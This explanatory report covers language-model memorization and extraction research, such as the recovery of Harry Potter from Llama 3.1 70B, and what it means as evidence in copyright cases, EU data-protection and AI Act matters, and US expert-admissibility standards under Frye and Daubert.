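# Interpretability findings as evidence of what a language model has stored

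## What it means for a language model to store a text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents, which often includes copyrighted books and news articles. Courts and regulators are asking whether the trained model still contains particular documents from the collection, or only general knowledge drawn from them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. A German court and an English court have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model itself holds a copy, though they considered different models. What counts as a copy is a legal question, but an expert witness needs exact terms to answer the factual question of what training left in the model.

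### Weights, tokens and decoding

A language model stores what it retains from training in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about seventy billion of them. During training, software compares the model's predictions with the actual next word across many documents and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. After training stops, using the model doesn't change its weights, though further training would.

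The model works with tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Researchers in this field often test fifty-token passages, which are therefore about 37 words long. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (32,000 for the first Llama models). Given some opening text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the".

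A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text by picking one token, adding it to the prompt and running the model again, repeating until the text is complete. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, except when small differences in hardware or numerical precision change the result. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so after "Harry" it might pick "Potter" on most runs and "Truman" on a few. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, where k is often 40. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at once and looks for the one that is most probable as a whole.

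Two runs can therefore differ even though the model has not changed. Commercial products such as ChatGPT also use software to screen prompts and outputs, and this software can withhold a text that the underlying model would have produced.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

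The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a fifty-token passage has a probability of about 0.5%, and a hundred-token passage 0.0027%. A model rarely assigns 90% to every token of ordinary prose. When a long passage still has a high probability, the usual explanation is memorization, provided the passage was not simply predictable.

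### Memorization and extraction

A language model has memorized a training text if its weights encode that specific text, so that the model gives it unusually high probability. Extraction is getting a memorized text out of the model by prompting it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and shows that some memorized text is too improbable to extract by sampling. For some books, a fifty-token passage needed a probability of only about $10^{-27}$ in Llama 3.1 70B to stand out from comparable text that the model could not have seen in training. Nobody could run the model often enough to sample such a passage, but its raised probability can still be measured.

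In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) gave an older definition, written for lawyers. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Any means of reconstruction counts, including means that nobody has found yet. In their example, OpenAI had claimed that its training methods kept ChatGPT from memorizing, but in late 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers devised a new technique and extracted large amounts of training text from it. They argue that the text had been in the model all along. The two definitions agree for most passages, but they can differ where a probability is measurably raised and no one can rebuild the wording, so an expert should state which one they are using.

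Extracting a text from a model is evidence about its weights because the text has no other source. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) recalls that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, produced passages identical to text in its training data without a meaningful prompt. He and his co-authors checked 1,800 candidates by hand and confirmed 600. He describes this number as a minimum because they stopped looking once they had made their point. The evidence gets weaker as the prompt supplies more of the text, and a model that repeats a passage already in its prompt gives no evidence of having stored it.

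### From exact wording to general knowledge

A model stores a text verbatim when it encodes the text's exact or nearly exact wording. Abstracted knowledge is what a model has learned from texts without their wording, such as facts, style and patterns. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) divide abstracted knowledge into two kinds. A model may answer questions about a document's facts in different words, or it may imitate the document's surface features, such as its layout and favored phrases, while producing new content. Either often happens without any verbatim memorization of the document.

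To study how models learn facts and wording, researchers had a language model invent events, people and places and write about them in forms such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on data that included 5% of this fiction and tested them with questions about it. Training on bare lists of the invented facts improved the models' answers least, and training on varied prose improved them more. The conditions that helped models learn the facts were not necessarily the ones that helped them learn the wording. A model's ability to answer questions about a book is therefore poor evidence that it has stored the book's sentences.

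A language model can also store a text almost word for word, which falls between storing its exact wording and storing only its facts. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 1 with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability of three continuations. Fitzgerald's exact words had a probability of 0.1431, or about one run in seven. The greedy continuation, which departs slightly from the novel, had 0.1477, and a third near-match had 0.0671. A test that used greedy decoding and required an exact match would therefore have detected no extraction. The three probabilities add up to 0.3579, so the model has at least that probability of producing the passage exactly or almost exactly. For certain other passages, the exact wording had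 no chance of appearing, but the near-exact versions had a combined probability of more than 0.85.

Closeness here is measured by the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get back to the original. The researcher chooses how many edits a "near-verbatim" copy may contain, and the number of copies counted rises or falls with that limit.

A model may well store both the gist of a text and some of its exact wording, such as the plot of a novel and two of its pages word for word. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can generalize from facts they first learned by rote. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) reports that gist-like and exact recall can emerge at different stages of the same memorization process in an image generator, though this is only weak evidence about text.

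### Two novels in one model

Lemley and Cooper contrast two books that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta. Both are in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. The comparison draws on experiments in Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

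For *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of chapter one, and let beam search add fifty tokens at a time. The output became the next prompt, cut to at most the latest 3,000 tokens, so the prompt soon contained only the model's own output. The researchers had to intervene at one point in the procedure. The model tended to signal the end of the text when a chapter closed, and they replaced that signal with the heading of the next chapter ("CHAPTER THREE"). This produced the whole 304-page book. Compared word by word with the original, the output scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting and American versus British spelling.

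In a simpler run that starts from "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", the next token of the novel has by far the highest probability at each step, so even greedy decoding follows the book. English grammar cannot account for this, because a married couple's name can begin many different sentences.

The same procedure failed with *Sandman Slim*. The researchers supplied the opening sentences and tried prompts of several lengths, but never got a near-verbatim continuation. The model instead wrote new first-person prose in a similar hard-boiled style. However, the narrator gives his name as James Stark and says that friends call him Sandman Slim, and neither name was in the prompt. The weights therefore stored something about the novel but, as far as this test could find, not its wording. Reviews and fan pages would carry the same names, so the output alone cannot show whether the model learned them from the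 novel itself.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also measured the share of each book that lies within passages the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, given the preceding fifty tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 90.89% of *Harry Potter* and 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*. For the older Llama 1 65B, the shares were 25.48% and 0.27%, and for Pythia 12B, a smaller model from another developer, they were 0.40% and 0.34%. All three models had trained on Books3. A book's presence in the training data is therefore very weak evidence of how much of it a model has stored, and a finding about one model does not carry over to another.

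*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. As far as this method could detect, most of the 14 models had not memorized most of the 200 books. A better method might still detect memorization of *Sandman Slim*. A court would want to know that Lemley has represented the defendants in Kadrey's case, although the *Harry Potter* result hardly helps Meta.

### Databases, compressed files and human memory

Lawyers on both sides compare models to other things, and each comparison is partly right. A database returns a stored entry when someone supplies a key, and a model that has memorized a text behaves similarly, except that it returns the text with a certain probability. Their internal organization is quite different. In a filing system, as Cooper and Grimmelmann describe it, each file occupies its own part of the disk and an index records where. In a model, a single weight can contribute to many unrelated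 outputs, and no index connects weights to documents. Cooper and Grimmelmann's hypothetical model of Disney comics may have no "Scrooge McDuck" weight.

Lemley and Cooper usefully suggest asking how much a user has to put in to get a work out. A user can open a file by giving only its name, but has to type all of *Hamlet* to get it out of Microsoft Word. Llama 3.1 70B produced a 304-page novel from a handful of tokens, which makes it much closer to the file.

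The comparison with compression has a mathematical basis, because anyone who has the model can record a passage of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Fifty tokens at 90% each take under 8 bits, while fifty tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 750. The saving comes from the weights, but it may reflect general patterns of English as much as a record of that passage, so compressing text well does not show that a model has memorized any. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that some parts of the JPEG are perfectly sharp.

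The comparison breaks down at retrieval. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, point out that standard software opens a PDF or an MP3 and returns the work exactly, every time. Extraction from a language model is noisy and depends partly on what the person prompting already has; the *Gatsby* passages came from prompts taken from *Gatsby*. Lemley and Cooper answer that the prompt affects whether a stored text becomes visible, not whether training stored it. They are right on this factual question, at least about *Harry Potter*, since a prompt of a few tokens cannot supply the text of a novel. The objection has more force for works that can be extracted only in fragments, because the person prompting must already have much of the book. Even then, it bears on whether the law should call the model a copy, not on whether the model contains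 the fragments.

Human memory is the loosest of the three comparisons, and Lemley and Cooper regret that the field's vocabulary encourages it. A language model does resemble human memory in that a longer cue brings out more. With prompts of 50 tokens, about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. Haviv and colleagues extend the comparison by arguing that researchers have rebuilt pictures from scans of the brains of people looking at them, yet nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy. But in those experiments a second system, trained on images, turns the brain signal into a picture, whereas a language model generates the text itself. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them exactly, which is not possible with a memory.

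### Where the text sits

An examiner can point to the ones and zeros that make up a document on a laptop, but Lemley and Cooper write that nobody can generally do this for a language model. They add that the people who build the models typically do not know which pieces of information a model has retained or where, so the companies are not hiding the answer. Their claim allows for exceptions, and a good deal of research tries to find them.

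An expert therefore has to work from three kinds of indirect evidence. Evidence of reproduction comes from prompting the model and comparing its output, or the probabilities behind the output, with the text in dispute. Mechanistic evidence comes from interpretability research in the narrow sense, which examines a model's internal components and alters them to see what changes. Training-data attribution works back from an output and estimates how much each training document contributed to it.

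## What has to be proved in copyright, privacy and AI Act disputes

Before choosing among these kinds of evidence, an expert needs to know which factual claim the dispute turns on. There are four candidates, and lawyers often run them together:

- The text was in the training data.
- The weights encode its wording.
- A user can readily obtain it from the model.
- The model holds only facts or style learned from it.

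Proving that a model was trained on a work, that it stores the work's text, that it shows that text to users, or that it holds only facts or style rarely proves any of the others. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on *Sandman Slim*, but researchers recovered almost none of its wording. A model can encode a passage that ordinary users never see because the product filters the output. A chatbot with web search can print an article that its weights don't contain. The claim that a model holds only facts or style usually comes from the defendant and is the hardest to prove, since a failed extraction may just mean that the method was too weak.

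### Expression and ideas

US copyright law protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts expressed. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any idea, procedure, system, concept, principle or discovery, however the author describes it. A journalist who reports that a factory has closed can stop others from copying the article but not from reporting the closure. If a model has only abstracted knowledge from the article, the journalist has no copyright claim over what the weights hold, though the copies the developer made for training are a separate matter.

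Haviv and colleagues explain that courts apply the rule by first filtering out unprotected material, such as facts and stock elements of a genre, and then comparing only what remains. The less that remains, the closer a copy must be to infringe. A news article made up mostly of facts gets "thin" protection, only against near-identical copying, while a novel gets "thick" protection, so someone who rewords it can still infringe by taking its developed characters and the structure of its story.

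An expert can measure the difference between verbatim storage and abstracted knowledge, but that difference does not quite match what copyright law protects. A count of memorized tokens can overstate infringement. Lemley and Cooper mention that models often memorize the copyright notice at the front of a book, because it appears in standard form in many books, and that memorizing it infringes nothing. A finding that the model holds "only" characters and plot can understate infringement, because a sufficiently developed character can be protected separately from the text. This could matter for Llama's new prose about a narrator called James Stark, which copied no sentences from *Sandman Slim*.

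A copyright claimant doesn't have to show that a model contains a whole work, because copying a small part can infringe if that part includes more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

### Munich and London

Two European courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this was in itself a reproduction under copyright law.

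OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for them in short, plain prompts, and the answers closely matched the originals. The court reasoned that lyrics of that length and complexity could not appear by chance, so the weights had to contain them. It did not require anyone to locate the lyrics inside the model. OpenAI objected that its weights hold only what the models learned from the training data as a whole, in the form of probabilities. The court considered the form irrelevant as long as someone can make the work perceptible again with technical help. Haviv and colleagues note that the court relied heavily on published computer science research.

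This finding hurt OpenAI's case more than it might have in the United States, because German law has no general fair use defense. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, but the Munich judges held that it does not cover lasting copies in the weights.

In the English case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy at some point, and that Stable Diffusion never had. In her judgment, as Lemley and Cooper quote it, she adopted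 the explanation that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that any single image has only a limited effect on them.

According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty got its trademark to appear in generated images by using prompts that copied the grammar and structure of real Getty captions. But the trademark recurs across a huge number of photographs, so reproducing it is weak evidence that the weights encode any one of them.

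The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich judges had nine texts that a chatbot had reproduced almost word for word. In London, the judge heard expert testimony that the images were not in the weights, and the claimant's main argument didn't depend on their being there. An English judge who saw a model output a 304-page novel could reach a different result without departing from the Getty reasoning.

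Andrés Guadamuz, a law lecturer, takes the opposite view of the pair in *Persistence of memorization*, a TechnoLlama blog post from the same month. He hopes that the Munich ruling will be an outlier, and he accuses the court of treating memorization as inevitable and therefore as infringement. He also says that claimants must prove that the model can reproduce specific works to have a case. GEMA seems to have done so for its nine songs, so his objection applies better to people who cite the ruling for works that nobody has extracted.

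Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's case was still on appeal at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the German music site laut.de. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the infringing-copy question. Lemley and Cooper, who checked some of their references as late as August 2026, still give the first-instance judgment as the English position.

The same Munich court has since largely sided with GEMA again, this time against the AI music company Suno. A central question, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), was whether the AI stores the songs. The case concerned six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying them directly, but *KI-Urteil* reports that it admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred Suno from reproducing the works or training on them without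 consent. That judgment is not final either.

### What US courts have decided

No US court has yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work in its training data, according to Lemley and Cooper. Several have come close to addressing this question.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, visual artists claimed that Stable Diffusion was an infringing derivative work, meaning a work based on theirs. Judge William Orrick dismissed that claim in 2023. The artists amended their complaint and quoted Stability's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, who had boasted of compressing a hundred terabytes of images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let the new version proceed. He held that the model might contain the works as mathematical representations, and that their being in that form did not defeat the claim at such an early stage. He was deciding whether the artists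 had alleged enough to continue, so the ruling is not evidence that the model contains the images.

*Kadrey v. Meta* began with a similar claim from book authors, that the Llama models were derivative works because they couldn't function without what they had taken from the books. Judge Vince Chhabria called this "nonsensical" in 2023. When he ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, he had test results showing that experts could not get Llama to produce more than fifty words from any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to make it repeat its training data. He concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. The finding fits the later measurements of *Sandman Slim*, Kadrey's own novel, but it applies only to the plaintiffs' books, which did not include *Harry Potter*.

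The ruling also doesn't establish that training is legal in general. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarizes it as holding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly. Judge Chhabria thought that the plaintiffs might have won by showing that AI-written books would flood the market for their own, and that they had presented no evidence of this.

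*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week by Judge William Alsup, is the most useful of the three cases on storage. The authors contended that Anthropic's trained models retained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this without deciding it, and still held that training was fair use. He gave weight to two facts: the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. He ruled against Anthropic only on the library of pirated books it had kept, and the parties then settled.

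So proof that a model's weights encode a book may not be enough to win a copyright case in the United States. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* describes *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as rulings about models that do not substantially reproduce their training works. A claimant who can show substantial reproduction has an argument that the plaintiffs in those cases lacked.

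In May 2025, the US Copyright Office wrote in the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that whether copying a model's weights reproduces a work depends on whether the model has memorized substantial protectable expression from it. If it has, the Office reasons, the weights are fixed in a tangible medium like any other file, and every download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cites no case for this. The report was released as a pre-publication version and does not bind courts, but an expert can directly address whether a model has memorized such expression.

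Other disputes are moving slowly. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models have its articles "substantially encoded" in their parameters, as Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* recounts. The court handling that group of cases postponed the last summary judgment briefs to November 2026 without setting a hearing, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has ruled against Ross, a defunct legal research startup that trained its software on summaries from Westlaw. But the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports.

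### The song lyrics cases against Anthropic

The next US ruling may come from *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. The case differs from the book cases because Anthropic's model, Claude, did output lyrics. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement that Anthropic would maintain "guardrails" against reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. Two months later, Judge Eumi Lee refused a preliminary injunction, reasoning that money could compensate for any harm.

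PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule, without a trial, that both the training and the outputs infringed and that neither was fair use. They argued that Anthropic had wanted its models to memorize lyrics. Authors Alliance quotes a line from an internal Anthropic report, cited in the publishers' motion, that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT." Such a document helps show what the company knew, but it can't establish whether a particular version of Claude encodes a particular song.

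Anthropic doesn't deny having trained on the lyrics. In its cross-motion, summarized in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company argues that the training was fair use, that whoever types the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in question. The publishers had appeared to concede something similar at an earlier hearing, where, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), they acknowledged that they or their investigators had produced at least some of the examples.

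If an investigator gets a lyric out of Claude with a short prompt, the result is as good evidence about the weights as if an ordinary user had typed the prompt, but it is poor evidence of how often the public obtains lyrics. Establishing that requires records of real use.

Shortly before Anthropic filed, the publishers tried to drop their claims that it was liable for its users' infringement. Judge Lee then paused the cases for ninety days (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days*, 2026) and moved the hearing to October 21, 2026. At that hearing, she appeared open to the fair use defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a second hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories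 of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). An expert could have helped by sorting the outputs into near-verbatim lyrics, mixtures of existing lyrics, and new lyrics in a familiar style.

No ruling on these motions had emerged by early December 2026. The publishers' second suit covers more than 20,000 songs. On November 4, a judge dismissed claims in that suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

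### When would a court call the weights a copy?

Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a physical object in which a work is fixed. The work can be fixed by any method "now known or later developed", but it must be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a passing moment, if necessary "with the aid of a machine". Lemley and Cooper point out that the statute can't be applied literally, because it defines "fixed" as something done with the author's authority, which would mean that no unauthorized copy counts as a copy. They expect courts to look at function instead, and to find that a model contains a work if and only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort.

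Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model holds something close to a set of instructions for printing the book, and following them gives the same result each time. On present evidence, it does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, since tens of thousands of attempts would not extract any significant part of that book.

Works that appear only once in a thousand runs are difficult to classify. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as an enormous tree that branches at each token. Nobody would say that the 999 outputs that match no existing book were already stored in the weights, so it seems odd to say this of the one that does match. They compare this with *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as the player arrives, and think a court would hold that planets nobody has visited are not yet fixed in the game. They conclude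 that the model probably contains the ingredients for such works rather than copies of them.

They acknowledge a problem with this test. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand may still be far more probable than any other continuation, each of which might have a probability of one in a hundred million. Beam search can then return the passage on every run, so the number of attempts needed depends on the decoding method as much as on the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can choose beam search, but a ChatGPT user can't, so the same weights might pass the test in one setting and fail it in the other. An expert who reports an extraction rate should state the decoding method used.

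The functional test also depends on the state of research. A model that does not count as a copy of a novel this year could count as one next year, without any change to its weights, because someone has found a better way to prompt it. Lemley and Cooper accept this consequence. They would prefer a rule based only on whether a model generates infringing output, but they doubt that current law allows it.

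A stricter view is that weights that encode a work are a copy of it, however hard they are to read. The words "later developed" and "with the aid of a machine" support this view, since Congress evidently didn't want the answer to depend on the reading equipment of the day. So do Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization, under which any means of reconstruction counts, and the Copyright Office's report, where the question is what the model has retained. The view is appealing because it bases the legal answer on a fact about the weights that doesn't change with the skill of the person prompting.

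Haviv and colleagues reply with the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It holds as much information as the readable file, but they think it is arguably not a copy. They make the same point about a deleted file that a specialist could rebuild from traces on a hard drive. These examples work well against the strictest view, under which a passage with a raised probability of $10^{-27}$ might count as a copy. They help a defendant much less if the model prints the work in response to its first few words, because anyone can then retrieve it.

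If the weights are a copy, the developer has infringed by making them, even if no user ever sees the text, unless a defense applies. Each download of an open-weight model makes another copy, so companies that publish their weights would face more liability than those that keep them private. Claimants could also ask for the model's destruction, as the New York Times has done. A court could avoid these results by treating a copy that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to matter, or by finding fair use, as in *Bartz*.

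### Should memorization and copyright be kept apart?

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Researchers designed extraction attacks to test privacy and security, where leaking any information is a failure. Those attacks do not distinguish protected expression from facts and boilerplate, and they ignore the role of the user, who starts the process and may supply much of the text. Haviv and colleagues would have experts assess outputs against copyright standards rather than examine what the weights contain. TechnoLlama argues that the law gives authors an exclusive right over reproduction but not over memorization.

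There are good policy reasons for this view, and Lemley and Cooper say they sympathize with it, but they doubt that it describes current US law. Courts have protected unpublished letters, so a work doesn't need to reach an audience to receive copyright, and the statute uses the same definition of a copy for protection and for infringement. They also reject the suggestion that models mostly memorize generic material, because researchers have extracted plenty of creative prose.

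Authors Alliance, which speaks for authors who favor wide access to their work, takes a middle position. It accepts that all models memorize something but argues that this should not rule out fair use. Google Books shows snippets of copyrighted books, and a court found that fair because a snippet does not replace the book. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much text a model reproduces. The group cites an experiment in which further training on Haruki Murakami's novels made models reproduce, in some cases, over 80% of a book by another author, which is far more than a snippet. But further training changes the weights, so the altered model is not the one the public uses.

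Until courts settle the matter, experts can adopt the useful part of the separation argument. They can report memorization as a fact, along with its extent and the effort needed to reveal it, and leave the judge to decide whether the result is a "copy".

### Personal data in a model

Storage also matters in privacy law, but the distinction between wording and abstracted knowledge is much less important there than in copyright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, however it is worded. A model that can state someone's illness in a new sentence therefore raises the same problem as one that quotes the medical file. A developer can answer a copyright claim by arguing that the model learned only facts, but in a data protection case that argument comes close to admitting that the model stores personal data.

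In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and asked authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use.

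The Board lists the kinds of evidence it expects, such as how the developer chose and cleaned the data, what it did in training to limit memorization, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat its training data. If the documentation does not let an authority confirm the claim of anonymity, the authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to account for its processing. The burden is on the developer to show that personal data cannot, for practical purposes, be obtained from the model, whereas in a copyright dispute the claimant normally has to prove that a text is present.

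Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the contrary position in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a large language model contains no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, which in the authority's view removes the link to any individual. On this view, people could assert their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful.

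The Hamburg data protection authority's argument that models store tokens rather than personal data is weak, because *Harry Potter* was also split into tokens and a model could still reproduce text from the novel. Its argument that extracting data about a particular person may take disproportionate effort is stronger, because the GDPR counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. But that is a reason to test each model, as the European Data Protection Board asks, and doesn't support a general rule that models contain no personal data. The Board's opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts.

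### What the AI Act requires developers to write down

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep records that can become evidence, though it doesn't require proof that a model contains a given text. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, has to describe the training data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned them. The provider must also explain the main design choices and keep dated and signed test reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a party relying on Annex IV needs to check whether it already applies to the system.

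Large language models themselves usually fall under other provisions of the AI Act. Article 53 and Annex XI require developers of general-purpose models to document their training data and testing, and to publish a summary of the training content. The summary describes sources in broad terms and will rarely name individual books. The fuller documentation goes to the authorities on request, and a novelist has no right under the Act to demand it.

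Such records can help prove that a text was in the training data, which would otherwise require an admission or a statistical argument. They can't prove that the weights encode the text. A developer's test report might come closer to proving that, if the developer tested for memorization and included the work in dispute.

### Which evidence for which claim

| Proposition | Forum where it matters | Evidence needed |
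|---|---|---|
| The text was in the training data | Copyright courts, for claims about training; AI Act authorities, when they check documentation | The developer's records or admission; failing that, membership inference or distinctive reproduced text |
| The weights encode the text's wording | Munich court in *GEMA*, where it was enough for infringement; English courts, if a claimant can show it; US courts, if they follow the Copyright Office | Near-verbatim output from a short prompt, or a probability well above that of matched controls |
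| A user can readily obtain the text | US courts, under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, and on fair use; any court hearing a claim about outputs | Extraction rate with the prompt length and decoding rule stated; tests of the actual product with its filters on; records of real use |
| The model holds only facts or style | Copyright courts, as a defense; little help under the GDPR | Failed extraction by methods that succeed on other texts in the same model; comparison of outputs with the work's protected expression, including characters and plot |
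| Nobody is reasonably likely to get personal data out of the model | National privacy authorities applying Opinion 28/2024 | Attack tests and records of how the developer limited memorization, with the burden on the developer |
| The provider has documented its data and tests | AI Act authorities | Annex IV file for a high-risk system; Annex XI file and public summary for a general-purpose model |

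## What courts ask of scientific evidence

A developer's records or admission may settle whether a text was in the training data. The other claims usually need an expert, and in a US federal court the judge decides whether the jury may hear that expert. The decision depends mostly on the expert's method, so a judge can exclude an expert who is right about a model but reached the answer in a way that nobody can check.

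### From Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. James Frye's lawyers wanted an expert to testify that he was telling the truth, based on changes in his blood pressure as he answered questions. The appeals court in Washington refused to allow the testimony. It required a scientific principle to be "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field" (quoted in Singh and Devi, 2026, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*).

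Frye is a simple test to apply because the judge only has to find out what scientists think of a method, not understand the science. But it shuts out good new methods, and it can let in bad ones when the "field" consists of the people who make a living from them. Singh and Devi doubt that forensic AI has any single professional consensus to consult. Interpretability has a similar problem, because the answer could depend on whether the judge asks machine learning researchers in general or the much smaller group who study models' internal components.

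New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and a few other states still use a version of Frye, and California has its own variant. Copyright claims can only go to federal court, where Frye doesn't apply, so an expert testifying about whether a model has stored song lyrics or novels will rarely be subject to these tests, though an expert in a state-court privacy or contract case might be.

The federal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical similarity to harmful substances, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human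 data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because scientists in the field did not generally accept the experts' approach.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that nothing in the Federal Rules of Evidence made general acceptance a precondition. The trial judge has to make sure that the testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable foundation, and the Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
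- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Courts weigh these factors flexibly, so an unpublished technique can pass, and general acceptance still counts in a technique's favor. The Court also required the testimony to "fit" the dispute. In its example, an expert on the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. The same problem arises when an expert uses a sound method to show that a developer trained a model on a book, then offers that finding as proof that the model's weights encode the book's wording.

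When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied Daubert and excluded the families' experts again, even though the new test seemed less strict than the old one.

### The gap between data and opinion

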